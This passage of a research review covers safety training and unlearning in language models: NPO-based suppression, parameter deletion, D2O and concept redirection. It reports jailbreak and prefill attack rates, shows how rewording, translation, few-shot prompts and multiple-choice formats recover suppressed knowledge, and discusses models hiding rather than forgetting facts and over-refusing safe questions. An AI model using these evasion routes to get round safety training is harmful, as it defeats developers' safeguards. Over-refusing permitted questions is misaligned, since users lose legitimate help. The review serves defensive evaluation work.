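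| DPO | 5.6% | 11.9% | 9.7% | 14.5% |
| Gradient ascent with a cutoff, plus refusals | 3.0% | 6.1% | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| NPO-based method | 1.4% | 4.4% | 2.0% | 6.9% |

With the NPO-based method, nearly all of the improvement carried over to unseen requests. Mistral's rate of harmful responses fell by 74.7 percentage points on trained requests and by 72.9 points on unseen ones. Training on only 20 requests lowered Vicuna's rate on unseen ones from 82.6 to 7.7 percent.

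The effect also appeared in larger models when Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models of 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters on unseen HarmBench requests. Hand-written jailbreaks succeeded 43 to 46 percent of the time before training, 23 to 40 percent after refusal training, and less than 1 percent after the NPO-based method. In another kind of attack, the attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and the model continues it. This worked on the 32-billion-parameter model 90 percent of the time before training, 91 percent after refusal training, and never after the NPO-based method. The NPO-based method's suppression therefore can't be limited to the opening words of an answer.

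These averages understate the remaining risk, because an attacker can try several prompts and needs only one to work. The 2024 version includes a stricter score, which counts a question as a failure if any of its 21 forms, plain or disguised, gets an unsafe response. By this score, the NPO-based method still failed on 45 percent of one set of unseen questions with Vicuna, and on 70 percent with Mistral. Zhang and colleagues point out that many of these responses agreed to help but described no harmful action, so the true figures may be considerably lower.

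### What the negative term contributes

The NPO-based method also trains the model to refuse, so the penalties may not account for its entire effect. Refusal training uses the same loss without the negative term, so comparing the two helps separate out what the penalties contribute. Adding that term lowered Mistral's rate of harmful responses to unseen HarmBench requests from 27.3 to 1.7 percent.

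Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by plotting the models' internal states. A jailbreak prompt moves a request far from the plain requests the model has learned to refuse, but the harmful answers to the plain and disguised versions stay close together, so penalizing one also affects the other.

They then kept the negative term and removed the refusals. Both Llama and Mistral responded to harmful requests with meaningless repetition, such as "useruseruser". Zhang and colleagues give no attack success rate for this variant, but such text contains no usable instructions. The negative term therefore seems able to suppress harmful answers without the refusals, which mainly determine what the model writes instead. The harmless answers are also necessary, because without them Llama's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability with a maximum of 10, fell from 6.78 to 3.23.

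### Why the suppression spreads

Suppression spreads to unpenalized responses partly because harmful answers share phrases. Many begin like a helpful list, and the same steps, such as using a false identity, recur in answers about quite different crimes. In one answer to an unseen request, the NPO-based method lowered the probability of the word "criminal" from 0.51 to about 0.00004.

Shared phrases can't be the whole explanation, because the model suppressed them selectively. The probability of "Here" as the opening word fell from 0.23 to practically zero in reply to an unseen harmful request, but only from 0.934 to 0.928 in reply to a question about business etiquette in Japan. In He and Glass's small models, by contrast, common words became less likely even in ordinary dialogue. The larger model must therefore have some internal way of distinguishing harmful contexts from harmless ones.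 Zhang and colleagues found that Mistral's internal states for harmful and harmless responses formed separate clusters even before they trained it.

The training also did not erase the underlying facts. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 harmless questions that draw on the same knowledge as the penalized answers, such as what legal uses a virtual private network has. Llama still gave detailed and useful answers to 97 percent of them, and Mistral to 99 percent. These results fit better with suppressing a kind of response than with unlearning harmful knowledge, which is how Zhang and colleagues describe their method.

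Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the shared component directly. Instead of training a model, they deleted some of its parameters. If L is minus the log-probability of a harmful response, setting a parameter w to zero changes L by approximately

−w × ∂L/∂w

A large positive value means w helps produce the response. Orgad and colleagues averaged this value over many harmful responses and set the highest-ranking parameters to zero, except those that also mattered for harmless tasks. They zeroed 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of all parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion.

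Researchers tested for generalization by choosing which parameters to delete using one type of harm, then measuring harmful answers of another type. If they chose the parameters using malware requests and tested on privacy violations, they first removed any request that involved both, such as one for malware that steals personal data. Deleting the parameters for any one type substantially reduced harmful answers of the other types. The sets of parameters for different harms overlapped considerably, but they shared almost no parameters with the set for answering trivia questions. Training against toxic English text likewise reduces toxic text in other languages.

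Orgad and colleagues also disabled refusal in some of the models before testing them. These models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text, much like the Llama and Mistral models that Zhang and colleagues trained without refusals. When Orgad and colleagues applied the same procedure to factual knowledge, they could not separate that knowledge from the model's other abilities. This may be one reason researchers find it easier to suppress a broad class of harmful answers than to suppress one fact without affecting related ones.

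Orgad and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad advice, such as risky medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Deleting the parameters for harmful responses did not prevent this, although deleting parameters chosen using the bad advice itself often did. Models evidently don't have a single component for everything people would call bad.

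Safety training seems to produce much of the separation between harmful and harmless abilities. Orgad and colleagues found this separation more clearly in safety-trained models than in their predecessors. In a sequence of OLMo models, it extended beyond refusal only from the DPO stage onward. But they found no separation in Mistral-7B-Instruct once they disabled its refusals, and Zhang and colleagues measured some of their largest ripple effects in models with that name. The parameters Orgad and colleagues identified can therefore be only part of the explanation.

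### Safe questions that the model now refuses

If training suppresses more than the specific responses it penalizes, it should also affect harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest measures this with 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Llama refused 4.0 percent of these before training with the NPO-based method and 29.6 percent afterwards. This suggests that the training suppressed answers to requests that sound harmful, including some answers that the developer would want.

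The refusal examples may have caused part of the rise. In the 2024 version, Vicuna refused 30.0 percent of the safe questions after refusal training alone, and Mistral refused 26.4 percent. With the negative term added, the rates were 24.0 and 19.6 percent, so penalizing harmful answers evidently doesn't always make models refuse more safe questions.

But over-refusal can also occur without any training on refusals. Orgad and colleagues deleted parameters behind harmful answers without training the models on new examples, and the models then refused more harmless questions about financial advice. Some of the deleted parameters apparently help to limit refusals, so the parameters behind harmful answers also support acceptable answers on related topics.

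### Harmful answers with little in common

The NPO-based method was less effective when a request could have many different harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues looked at its failures under an attack in which a second language model keeps revising the request. One request was for a persuasive article claiming that people had inflated the death toll of the Armenian genocide for political reasons. Two sampled articles made different arguments, whereas two sets of instructions for building a weapon had many steps in common. Penalizing one article therefore does little to suppress another that argues differently.

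They also tested Llama on 240 requests from 16 risk categories, using automatically optimized jailbreaks. Many of the failures involved bias, hate or harm to children, where the harm is often implicit. For instance, a request to sort personal profiles by nationality can produce a discriminatory answer that contains no dangerous information. Other failures involved privacy, extremism or sexual content, where policies may differ on whether the same answer is harmful. In these cases the penalty may have no common feature to act on, and developers may disagree about which answers to penalize.

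A benchmark full of requests for step-by-step instructions will therefore show more generalization than one full of requests for propaganda or biased judgments, even if the training is identical.

### Weaker results from another team

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, found a much smaller effect when they tested the NPO-based method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a mixture of six kinds of jailbreak. The method reduced the attack success rate from 16.43 percent, without any defense, to 15.65 percent. A stronger form of refusal training, in which developers repeatedly attack the model and train it to refuse the attacks that succeed, did slightly better, at 15.10 percent. On the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, the NPO-based method did better, at 13.45 percent against 15.20 percent for this refusal training.

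The teams used different models and attacks, and Wang and colleagues may also have applied the method less forcefully. In their test, refusals of safe questions rose from 3.2 to 5.44 percent, while Zhang and colleagues measured a rise from 4.0 to 29.6 percent in Llama-3.1. A weaker penalty on harmful answers would produce both less generalization and less over-refusal. Each team was also comparing its own method with others, and researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method carefully. The ripple-effect study found a large difference between its method and plain refusal training, but that doesn't establish that negative examples work better than refusal training that includes attacks.

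*SafeLLM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) seems to confirm the advantage of acting on harmful responses. It reports that jailbreaks with unseen questions succeeded against Vicuna 79.7 percent of the time without defense, 66.1 percent after refusal training and 21.9 percent after DPO. The paper's own method, which edits the parameters behind individual harmful tokens, lowered the rate to 6.2 percent.

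Some of the other numbers in *SafeLLM* are puzzling, however. For undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat, it reports 37.0 percent on plain requests and 76.0 percent with jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues measured 0 and 30.3 percent for that model, but their figures for Mistral, 37.0 and 76.7 percent, nearly match the ones *SafeLLM* reports for Llama. Until someone explains the resemblance, *SafeLLM* adds little independent support.

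### Learning from human-labeled negatives

Good examples can be unreliable as well as expensive. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, found that many of the preferred responses in public safety datasets are themselves toxic, and that people's preferred and rejected responses often differ little in harmfulness. They therefore kept only the human labels for bad responses. Their method, distributional dispreference optimization (D2O), compares each bad response y⁻ with K responses y₁, …, y_K that the model itself has written:

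L = −log σ( (β/K) Σᵢ log [π(yᵢ | x) / π_ref(yᵢ | x)] − α log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

This loss is close to the DPO loss, but it replaces the single preferred response with an average over the model's own responses. If one of these is harmful, the others dilute its effect. Duan and colleagues used 11 of the model's own responses for each bad response and set both α and β to 0.1.

They trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, on about 14,000 prompts and tested it on 1,582 others. A separate model scored how harmful the answers were (lower is better). GPT-4 judged whether each answer was better than the original Alpaca's, and ties did not count as wins.

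| Training | Harmfulness score | Wins against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | – |
| Gradient ascent on bad responses | 1.21 | 20.1% |
| DPO with human-labeled pairs | −1.02 | 32.4% |
| DPO with the same data as D2O | −2.97 | 52.4% |
| D2O | −4.27 | 61.8% |
| D2O without the model's own responses | −0.91 | 34.3% |
| D2O without moral instructions during sampling | 1.09 | 21.8% |

Without the model's own responses, D2O's loss has only the negative term and becomes a form of NPO. This variant lowered the harmfulness score on unseen prompts from 1.36 to −0.91, about as far as DPO did with human-labeled pairs. A negative-only loss can therefore generalize without refusals or other good examples in the training data. The helpfulness score also fell, from −11.86 to −13.49, so the model may have become less harmful partly by giving less useful answers.

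Most of D2O's advantage, however, came from the responses that the harmful ones were compared with. Duan and colleagues sampled these after adding varied instructions to the prompts, including moral ones, to get safer and more diverse answers. Without these instructions, the harmfulness score was 1.09, little better than the original model's. D2O therefore still needs good responses, even though people don't have to label them.

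Duan and colleagues also tried D2O on Phi-3-mini, a smaller model, and used GPT-4o to select better responses as positive examples. The harmfulness score hardly changed, from −15.13 to −15.35, while the helpfulness score rose from −2.16 to 0.78. Once the positive examples were good enough to make the model safe, improving them further mostly made its answers more useful.

### The case for negative constraints

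Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, gives a general argument that negative training should generalize well. Which of two answers is better depends on who is asking, what they already know and many other things, so no finite set of comparisons can capture it. An answer's faults are often simpler, such as contradicting a known fact or containing instructions for making malware. Cheng argues that prohibitions on such faults are separate, checkable and finite in number. Each new prohibition rules out more responses and never readmits any that an earlier one excluded. With enough prohibitions, almost all the remaining responses should be acceptable.

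Cheng compares this to Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which one counterexample can refute a general claim but no number of confirming cases can prove it. As further support, Cheng cites studies in which negative training did as well as methods that also use positive signals. In one, researchers improved a model's mathematical reasoning by penalizing wrong solutions without rewarding right ones.

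The ripple-effect study partly supports this. Penalizing answers to 20 requests protected against unseen jailbreaks better than refusal training on 100 requests did, and harmful instructions seem to have enough in common for a small sample to represent many others. But a negative label establishes only that one response is bad, so the logic of refutation doesn't explain the result. The suppression spreads to requests that the model processes similarly, which is also why it affected safe questions about killing a computer process.

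A training step against one bad response can make another more likely, so prohibitions can conflict in training even though they can be added to a list of rules without conflict. The prohibitions also aren't always finite and checkable. Zhang and colleagues' failures occurred where harm was implicit, depended on policy, or could be produced in countless ways.

Even many prohibitions can leave a model free to give blank replies or repeat itself endlessly, since neither involves malware or a false statement. Penalizing wrong solutions in mathematics can work because the model already gives right solutions a substantial probability, which can increase as wrong ones become less likely. In the safety experiments, the researchers usually had to supply the alternative themselves, through refusals, harmless answers or instructions to behave morally.

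Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive examples, and limits the argument to safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency. The Phi-3-mini result fits that division. But even a model trained only for safety needs something safe to write, and models trained with penalties alone produced blank space in Yao and colleagues' experiments and "useruseruser" in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

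## Does suppressed content stay hidden when the question is put another way?

Harmful answers resemble one another, which helps suppression spread to requests that training didn't penalize. Training has fewer such similarities to draw on when it targets a single fact. To make a model forget that Stephen King was born in 1947, a developer has to make "1947" less likely however someone asks for his birth year, without changing what the model knows about other novelists or other events of 1947.

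Training examples for unlearning usually state a fact in only one form, such as a question with its answer. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, found that the more a test differs from that form, the weaker the forgetting is. They call this form-dependent bias.

### One fact, four kinds of question

Ye and colleagues built ORT, a benchmark about 200 famous people that extends the earlier benchmark RWKU. They made Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model forget one person at a time, then asked for the same facts in different ways. Some tests are direct questions, and others are sentences with a blank to fill in. Each fill-in-the-blank test also has a multiple-choice version, which the model answers with a letter instead of the missing words. Each direct question also has a variant in which the model must spell out its answer one character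 at a time. This changes the tokens it has to write, because "author" and "a, u, t, h, o, r" are made of different tokens.

They compared four training methods. Gradient ascent and NPO used ordinary text about the person. Refusal tuning taught the model to answer questions about the person with something like "I don't know", and DPO taught it to prefer such a refusal to its original answer. The table shows how far the probability of the correct answer fell in Llama, as a percentage of its value before training, averaged over the first 100 people. The numbers in parentheses are the falls for facts the model should have kept.

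| Method | Direct question | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.5 (8.4) | 49.0 (21.0) | 20.0 (8.4) | 14.6 (4.2) |
| NPO | 46.8 (6.4) | 53.4 (21.3) | 19.6 (6.9) | 17.3 (5.3) |
| Refusal tuning | 58.1 (48.1) | 34.0 (29.1) | 5.7 (5.3) | 19.2 (13.9) |
| DPO | 48.9 (33.0) | 27.3 (20.4) | 4.5 (1.2) | 11.6 (6.1) |

Refusal tuning lowered the probability by 58 percent on direct questions, which look like its training examples, by 34 percent on fill-in-the-blank questions, and by only 5 to 6 percent on multiple-choice questions. Ye and colleagues call this cross-task transfer failure. Gradient ascent worked about as well on fill-in-the-blank questions as on direct ones, probably because ordinary text doesn't tie a fact to one question format. But its effect dropped from 49 percent on fill-in-the-blank questions to 20 percent on multiple-choice versions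 of the same questions. Ye and colleagues call this unseen token generalization failure, because the multiple-choice answer consists of tokens that training never penalized.

The numbers in parentheses show that, on direct questions, refusal tuning made the facts the model should have kept 48 percent less likely, almost as large a fall as for the facts it was supposed to forget. The model had mostly learned to refuse direct questions and had barely learned which people it should refuse to discuss. Gradient ascent and NPO were much more selective on the same questions.

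Mistral's results were less clear. Gradient ascent and NPO lowered the probability of the right letter by only 3 to 4 percent, less than refusal tuning did (11 percent). On spelled-out answers, NPO caused a fall of 80 percent for the facts to be suppressed but also 72 percent for the facts to be kept, so the model had mostly become worse at spelling out answers of any kind. The form in which suppression fails therefore depends on the model as well as the method.

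### Why the answer letter escapes

Suppose the training text contains "Stephen King was born in 1947", and gradient ascent makes "1947" less likely after "Stephen King was born in". A multiple-choice question might list 1947 as option A. The model then only has to match that option to the information it has stored and output "A", a token the training text never used as an answer.

The overlap between gradients supports the same conclusion. In the last layer, the overlap between the gradients for completing the sentence and for choosing a letter is close to zero, because "A" is very unlikely after "Stephen King was born in" and "1947" is very unlikely where the model has to give a letter. Any effect of suppressing the completion on the letter therefore has to come through earlier layers, where the model recalls the fact before putting it into words. Gradient ascent lowered the probability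 of the right letter by 20 percent in Llama, so it must have changed those layers somewhat. However, part of that drop is general damage, since the right letter also became 8 percent less likely for facts the model should have kept.

Guessing also raises multiple-choice scores. With four options, a model that lacks the relevant knowledge will still choose the right letter about 25 percent of the time on average, though it can give the right words a probability of almost zero. Llama's multiple-choice score fell from 71.5 percent to 57.2 percent after gradient ascent. That is a 20 percent drop from its original score but, assuming four options per question, a 31 percent drop in its advantage over guessing. By the same calculation, refusal tuning removed 9 percent of that advantage. With this correction, the multiple-choice losses are closer to the fill-in-the-blank losses but still smaller.

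### What multiple-choice scores measure

Picking 1947 from a list is easier than producing it without one. For a developer who cares only about what the model tells people, ORT's multiple-choice results may therefore overstate the problem, because a user who doesn't already have the options still might not get the answer. But in the spelling test, Llama had to produce the whole answer without options, and gradient ascent made that answer only 15 percent less likely, compared with 42 percent when Llama could write it normally.

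A model may be able to choose the right answer without knowing the fact. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on up to 500 of them. Its accuracy then rose significantly on the remaining questions, although it had never seen the facts they tested. The right options must share some feature that a model can learn to recognize. Such cues could also keep ORT's scores high after a model has lost a fact, and nobody has a reference model retrained without the data on real celebrities to show how high.

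The result also depends on how answers are scored. Feng and colleagues found that a prompt attack made an unlearned model choose the right multiple-choice letter almost as often as the original model did. When they scored the answer text instead, the same attack hardly helped.

According to *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025), multiple-choice questions can distinguish hiding from forgetting, because a model that merely hides a fact will still favor the right option, while one that has lost it should give every option about the same probability. Refusal tuning seems to hide knowledge. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer "I don't know" to questions about hazardous biology, but the models still did well on multiple-choice questions from the same field, so testing with open questions alone would have wrongly suggested that they lacked the knowledge.

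Equal probabilities can also be a sign of damage. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on WMDP, a set of four-option questions about knowledge useful for making weapons. NPO and RMU brought its accuracy on the biology questions down to 27 or 28 percent, close to guessing. But NPO had lowered the scores of all four answer letters to similar values, and the model treated with NPO answered one open question by repeating "@nate".

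Fan and colleagues asked open questions and used a classifier to check whether each reply contained the correct answer. The original model succeeded 70 percent of the time, the NPO model 2 percent and the RMU model 16 percent. So a model that picks multiple-choice answers no better than chance may still produce some of the facts when it answers freely.

Gu and colleagues found another misleading sign of forgetting. When they added "I don't know" as a fifth and final option to each question, models trained with gradient ascent or related methods chose it often, but they chose it about as often when its text was "I like the weather in California". When the researchers randomized the added option's position, the NPO model picked "I don't know" 19 percent of the time, about what guessing among five options would give, so it had been avoiding the first four positions regardless of their content.

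A tester who asks only open questions can therefore miss knowledge that a model still has but refuses to give. If the questions are all multiple-choice, the tester can wrongly conclude that a broken model merely lacks the knowledge. Testers need both kinds of question, along with ordinary questions on other subjects to check whether the model still works.

### Rewording the question in English

A smaller change keeps the format and alters only the words. Doshi and Stickland tried this on Zephyr and Llama-3-8B-Instruct after training them to forget either biology in general or the hazardous material in WMDP. They used RMU and a form of gradient ascent with a retain loss. They then rewrote the multiple-choice questions as conversations or poems, replaced technical terms with common words, or put irrelevant text in front. They also translated the questions and tried prompts that began with five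 answered questions from another subject.

The main reported result is an increase in accuracy of up to 1,750 percent after translation, from 1.0 to 17.8 percent. Guessing would have scored 25 percent. The models scored lower because they often failed to give any usable answer.

Across 12 combinations of model, method and subject, the most effective change was a translation in five cases and a set of answered examples in another five. An English rewording was most effective only once, when removing technical terms raised Llama's accuracy on cybersecurity from 6.0 to 16.4 percent. That gain came from the model answering more often, while its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 33.6 to 27.4 percent.

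Putting answered examples in the prompt recovered more. After gradient ascent to suppress its biology knowledge, Llama answered 11.7 percent of the biology questions correctly, and 39.6 percent when five answered chemistry questions came first. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 57.2 to 64.3 percent. These figures imply that it gave a usable answer to about 20 percent of the questions without the examples and about 62 percent with them. The training had left a good deal of biology knowledge in the model and had mainly stopped it from answering.

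In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested many of these rewordings on eight unlearning methods. Most of the models scored about the same as they did on the original questions. Format was again part of the reason for low scores. A Zephyr model trained with RMU answered with a valid letter only 40 percent of the time, and about 40 percent of those answers were right, compared with 66.5 percent for the original model. Both Jang and colleagues and Fan and colleagues found that prompt attacks can recover more answers from some unlearned models.

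Tests on TOFU avoid the problem of answer letters because the model writes its answers in full. Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, had a GPT model reword TOFU's questions without copying more than three words in a row. They used several methods to make a one-billion-parameter Llama model forget two authors. Their own method raises the loss on the forget set only until it passes a chosen threshold, and can then continue training on the retain set alone.

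The methods that cut correct answers to the original questions almost to zero also worked on the reworded ones, where the model got 0.5 to 2.5 percent right. With 40 questions, 2.5 percent is a single answer. Methods that suppressed the original answers less did much worse on the rewordings. After a method called BLUR, the model answered 36 percent of the original questions correctly and 49 percent of the reworded ones, nearly the same as its 50 percent on the rewordings before any forgetting. After another method, PDU, it answered 8 percent of the original questions correctly but 37 percent of the reworded ones, so a test using only the original wording would have made PDU look nearly successful.

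Strong suppression lowered the model's score on originally worded questions about the other invented authors. The score fell from 90 percent to 68 percent with the method of Choi and colleagues, and it fell further with the other methods that passed the test.

*TULIP* (2026) reports a less favorable result for NPO and SimNPO, whose forget quality drops sharply on TOFU's own rephrased questions. The two findings are compatible because forget quality depends on how closely the model matches a retrained reference, so it can drop even when the model gives few correct answers. *TULIP* attributes the drop to the two methods suppressing responses to the original questions, while its own method changes the internal states from which the answer can be read.

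An average score can also hide a single rewording that recovers the suppressed content. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) therefore asks each question in several ways and counts the most revealing answer. The choice of wordings matters because *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that some kinds of English paraphrase, such as changing a modal verb, leave the content more accessible than others do.

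### The wording in which the model learned the fact

Before any forgetting, the small Llama model in the experiment by Choi and colleagues answered 82.5 percent of the original questions about the two authors but only 50 percent of the reworded ones. It had learned many of these facts in a way that depended on the wording, so forgetting them may depend on the wording too.

In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) tested this by training some models on one wording of each fact and others on three. They used facts about TOFU's fictitious writers and a second set of 862 facts about 100 invented people, such as that Richard Perry is Reid Perry's father. They then tried to remove some of the facts, using either gradient ascent or a method that fine-tunes a copy of the model on the facts to be forgotten and subtracts the resulting change in parameters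 from the original model. They used new wordings for both the removal and the test, so suppressing only the training sentences couldn't produce a good result.

Forgetting was harder when the model had learned the facts to be forgotten in three wordings and the facts to be kept in one. It was easier when this was reversed. Forgetting also worked better when every fact had three wordings than when every fact had one. Wu and colleagues suggest that varied wording leads the model to store facts in a more structured way, which makes it easier to remove one without the others, but their experiments don't test this explanation directly.

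How facts were grouped in the training text mattered more. Wu and colleagues trained models on biographical paragraphs that each combined several facts, such as a man's birthplace, job and children's names, and then tried to remove one or a few facts from each paragraph. Their score is 0.5 if the model loses the facts it should keep as fast as those it should forget, and higher if the forgetting is selective. With one exception, the scores stayed close to 0.5, compared with about 0.6 or more when each training text contained a single fact. It was easier to make the model forget a whole paragraph, or to make it forget one fact when each fact had its own sentence.

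All of these results concern facts that the models learned in fine-tuning. We don't yet know whether they also hold for facts learned in pretraining, when a model learns most of what it knows. If they do, it would be hard to make a model forget a celebrity's family but not her films, because web pages and encyclopedias routinely mix the two. It would also mean that benchmarks like TOFU, which teach each fact in a separate question and answer, make selective forgetting look easier than it is.

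### Redirecting the concept

Wu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a model can attach all the facts in a biography to its internal representation of the person's name. A developer could therefore change how the model represents the name instead of suppressing individual answers. Ye and colleagues do this with rank-one concept redirection (ROCR), which edits the model directly and needs no training examples or negative labels. After the edit, the model processes the name "Stephen King" as if it referred to someone else, such as Donald Trump.

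The edit changes a matrix W in each of three early layers. Let k be the average activation that feeds into W at the last token of King's name, measured over five sentences. Let h_f be the model's internal state for King at that layer and h_t its state for Trump. The new matrix works out to

W′ = W + (h_t − h_f)(Pk)ᵀ / (1 + kᵀPk)

P is a projection that removes the directions in which other text produces activations, so the added term is close to zero for that text. Ye and colleagues estimated these directions from 100,000 Wikipedia entries. When King's name appears, the term adds most of the difference between King and Trump to the layer's output, and later layers retrieve facts about Trump. One such edit took 21 seconds, while DPO took up to 40 minutes.

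In Llama, redirection lowered the probability of the correct answer by 71 percent on direct questions, 60 percent on fill-in-the-blank questions, 29 percent on spelled-out answers and 24.5 percent on multiple choice. It outperformed all four training methods on every question form, and the probability of correct answers about facts the model was meant to keep fell by at most 8 percent. In Mistral, NPO produced a larger drop than redirection on fill-in-the-blank questions (55 percent against 45), but it also caused a 32 percent drop on those the model should still have been able to answer.

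Redirection still depends heavily on the form of the question. On multiple-choice questions, Llama still gave the right letter a probability of 54 percent, and in Mistral that probability fell by only 19 percent. In both models, the effect was about three times as large on direct questions. When Ye and colleagues redirected the name toward a refusal instead of another person, the results varied even more across forms.

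Two other methods that act on internal states also worked well on reworded questions. *TULIP*'s edit remained effective on TOFU's rephrased questions. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that checks each prompt at run time and shifts the model's activations if the prompt concerns the forget set. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, this method gave identical results on original and paraphrased questions. Both tests changed the wording of the question, which is a milder challenge than replacing the answer with a letter.

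Redirection also makes the model give false answers. When asked for King's first published novel, it named *The Art of the Deal*. Gu and colleagues argue that a made-up answer misleads users more than admitting ignorance would. They add that replacing one entity with another doesn't naturally extend to a broad field such as hazardous biology, which has no single name to redirect. Redirecting King's name to random noise suppressed the facts almost as well, so the method doesn't depend on giving him another man's biography.

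The edit also applies to everything the model associates with the name, so it can't remove King's childhood address and leave his novels. It takes effect when the name appears in the prompt, so it probably wouldn't change the model's answer to a question such as "Who wrote *Carrie*?", which doesn't contain the name.

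## Does the suppression carry over to other languages and scripts?

Translation replaces nearly every token of a question, and usually every token of the answer. If training has only made certain English words less likely, the same request in Korean should still get the old answer. But training on English examples alone made models much less toxic in many other languages, which suggests that it affects more than particular English words. Experiments with facts about invented authors suggest the opposite, because models that stopped giving a fact in one language could often still give it in others.

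### English training against toxic text

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, applied DPO to 24,576 English prompts, each with a preferred harmless continuation and a rejected toxic one. They tested the models on about 1,000 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, in 17 languages. For each prompt they sampled 25 short continuations and counted the prompt as a failure if an automatic scorer rated any of them toxic.

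| Model | Parameters trained | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion | All | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | All | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | Adapters | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Adapters | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Adapters | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23, 8 billion | Adapters | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because Li and colleagues trained only small added components (adapters) in them, which made up less than 2 percent of the parameters. Even so, the failure rate of Llama 3, which was trained mostly on English text, fell by more than two thirds.

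Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, trained newer models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, on the same English pairs. DPO again reduced toxicity in both English and other languages. Ordinary fine-tuning on only the preferred continuations increased toxicity, so the rejected continuations seem essential to the improvement with DPO.

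The training that reduced toxicity also made Llama 3.1 reply in the wrong language more often, so a German prompt might get a harmless reply in another language. The two Aya models kept to the language of the prompt but wrote less fluently. Neplenbroek and colleagues scored only the replies in the right language, so switching languages did not itself count as a reduction in toxicity.

### Neurons that several languages share

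Li and colleagues looked for the cause inside mGPT. Each layer of the model contains thousands of neurons. A neuron becomes active when the model's internal state matches a certain pattern, and adds a fixed vector to that state, which makes particular tokens more likely. The researchers used a classifier trained on English comments to pick out the 100 neurons whose vectors pointed most strongly toward toxicity. Thirty-six of them were active when the model continued toxic English prompts.

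Some of these neurons promoted related words in several languages. One raised the probability of "propaganda" and "corrupt" along with the first letters of the Russian word for propaganda. When Li and colleagues turned down all 36, out of 196,608 neurons in the model, the average toxicity score across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032 without any training. When they turned up four, the model completed "I want to" with obscenities in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. After DPO on English text, the 36 neurons were less active in every language, so the English training had suppressed a mechanism the model also used in the other languages.

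If this account is right, transfer should be strongest for languages that the model represents much as it represents English. Li and colleagues checked this with a retrieval test on 200 toxic prompts. For each prompt in another language, they found the English prompt with the most similar internal state in the model, and counted a success if it was a translation of the original. Languages with higher retrieval accuracy also showed larger reductions in toxicity (correlation 0.73). Spanish, Italian and Dutch were among the best on both measures. The smallest reductions were in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in mGPT's training data.

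Neplenbroek and colleagues reproduced the link with sentence similarity only for Gemma 2. A language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, was a better predictor in most of their models, though not in the Aya models. The two measures are hard to separate because a model trained on more Korean will probably also align Korean more closely with English.

### Forgetting the same facts in 174 languages

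Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues ran the largest test with facts in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*. They translated TOFU's questions about invented authors into 174 language-script combinations, 101 of which are low-resource, meaning that little digital text exists in them. They taught the facts to small models from the Tiny Aya, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families in one language at a time, using 27 languages in all. They then made each model forget 20 authors in the same language it had learned about them in.

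Their main measure is residual access, which compares three versions of a model. Let p_F be the average probability of the right answer before forgetting, p_U the probability after forgetting, and p_O the probability in a retrained reference that never saw the 20 authors. Residual access is

R = (p_U − p_O) / (p_F − p_O)

and removal is 1 − R. Suppose that the right answer has a probability of 0.90 before forgetting and 0.10 in the reference. If forgetting lowers it to 0.30, then R is 0.20 / 0.80, so a quarter of the access is left and removal is 75 percent. If forgetting lowers it to 0.02, R is −0.10 and removal is 110 percent. The model now gives the right answer less probability than a model that never learned it, which is a sign of overshooting rather than of better forgetting.

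To compare methods fairly, Skow and colleagues stopped each run once removal in the training language reached about 95 percent. They then asked the model the same questions in the other languages and scored its answers, leaving out languages in which it had never properly learned the facts.

| Method | Removal in the training language | Average removal in other languages | Other languages with at least 90% removal | Access left in the worst language |
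|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 81.8% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 110.5% | 71.1% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 63.5% | 18.0% | 75.4% |

SimNPO averaged 82 percent, but fewer than a third of the other languages reached 90 percent, and the worst, which is the only one an attacker needs, kept half of its access. RMU matched the reference almost exactly in the training language but left three quarters of the access in the worst other language. This may be because the same question in another language produces internal states that RMU's training hardly affected.

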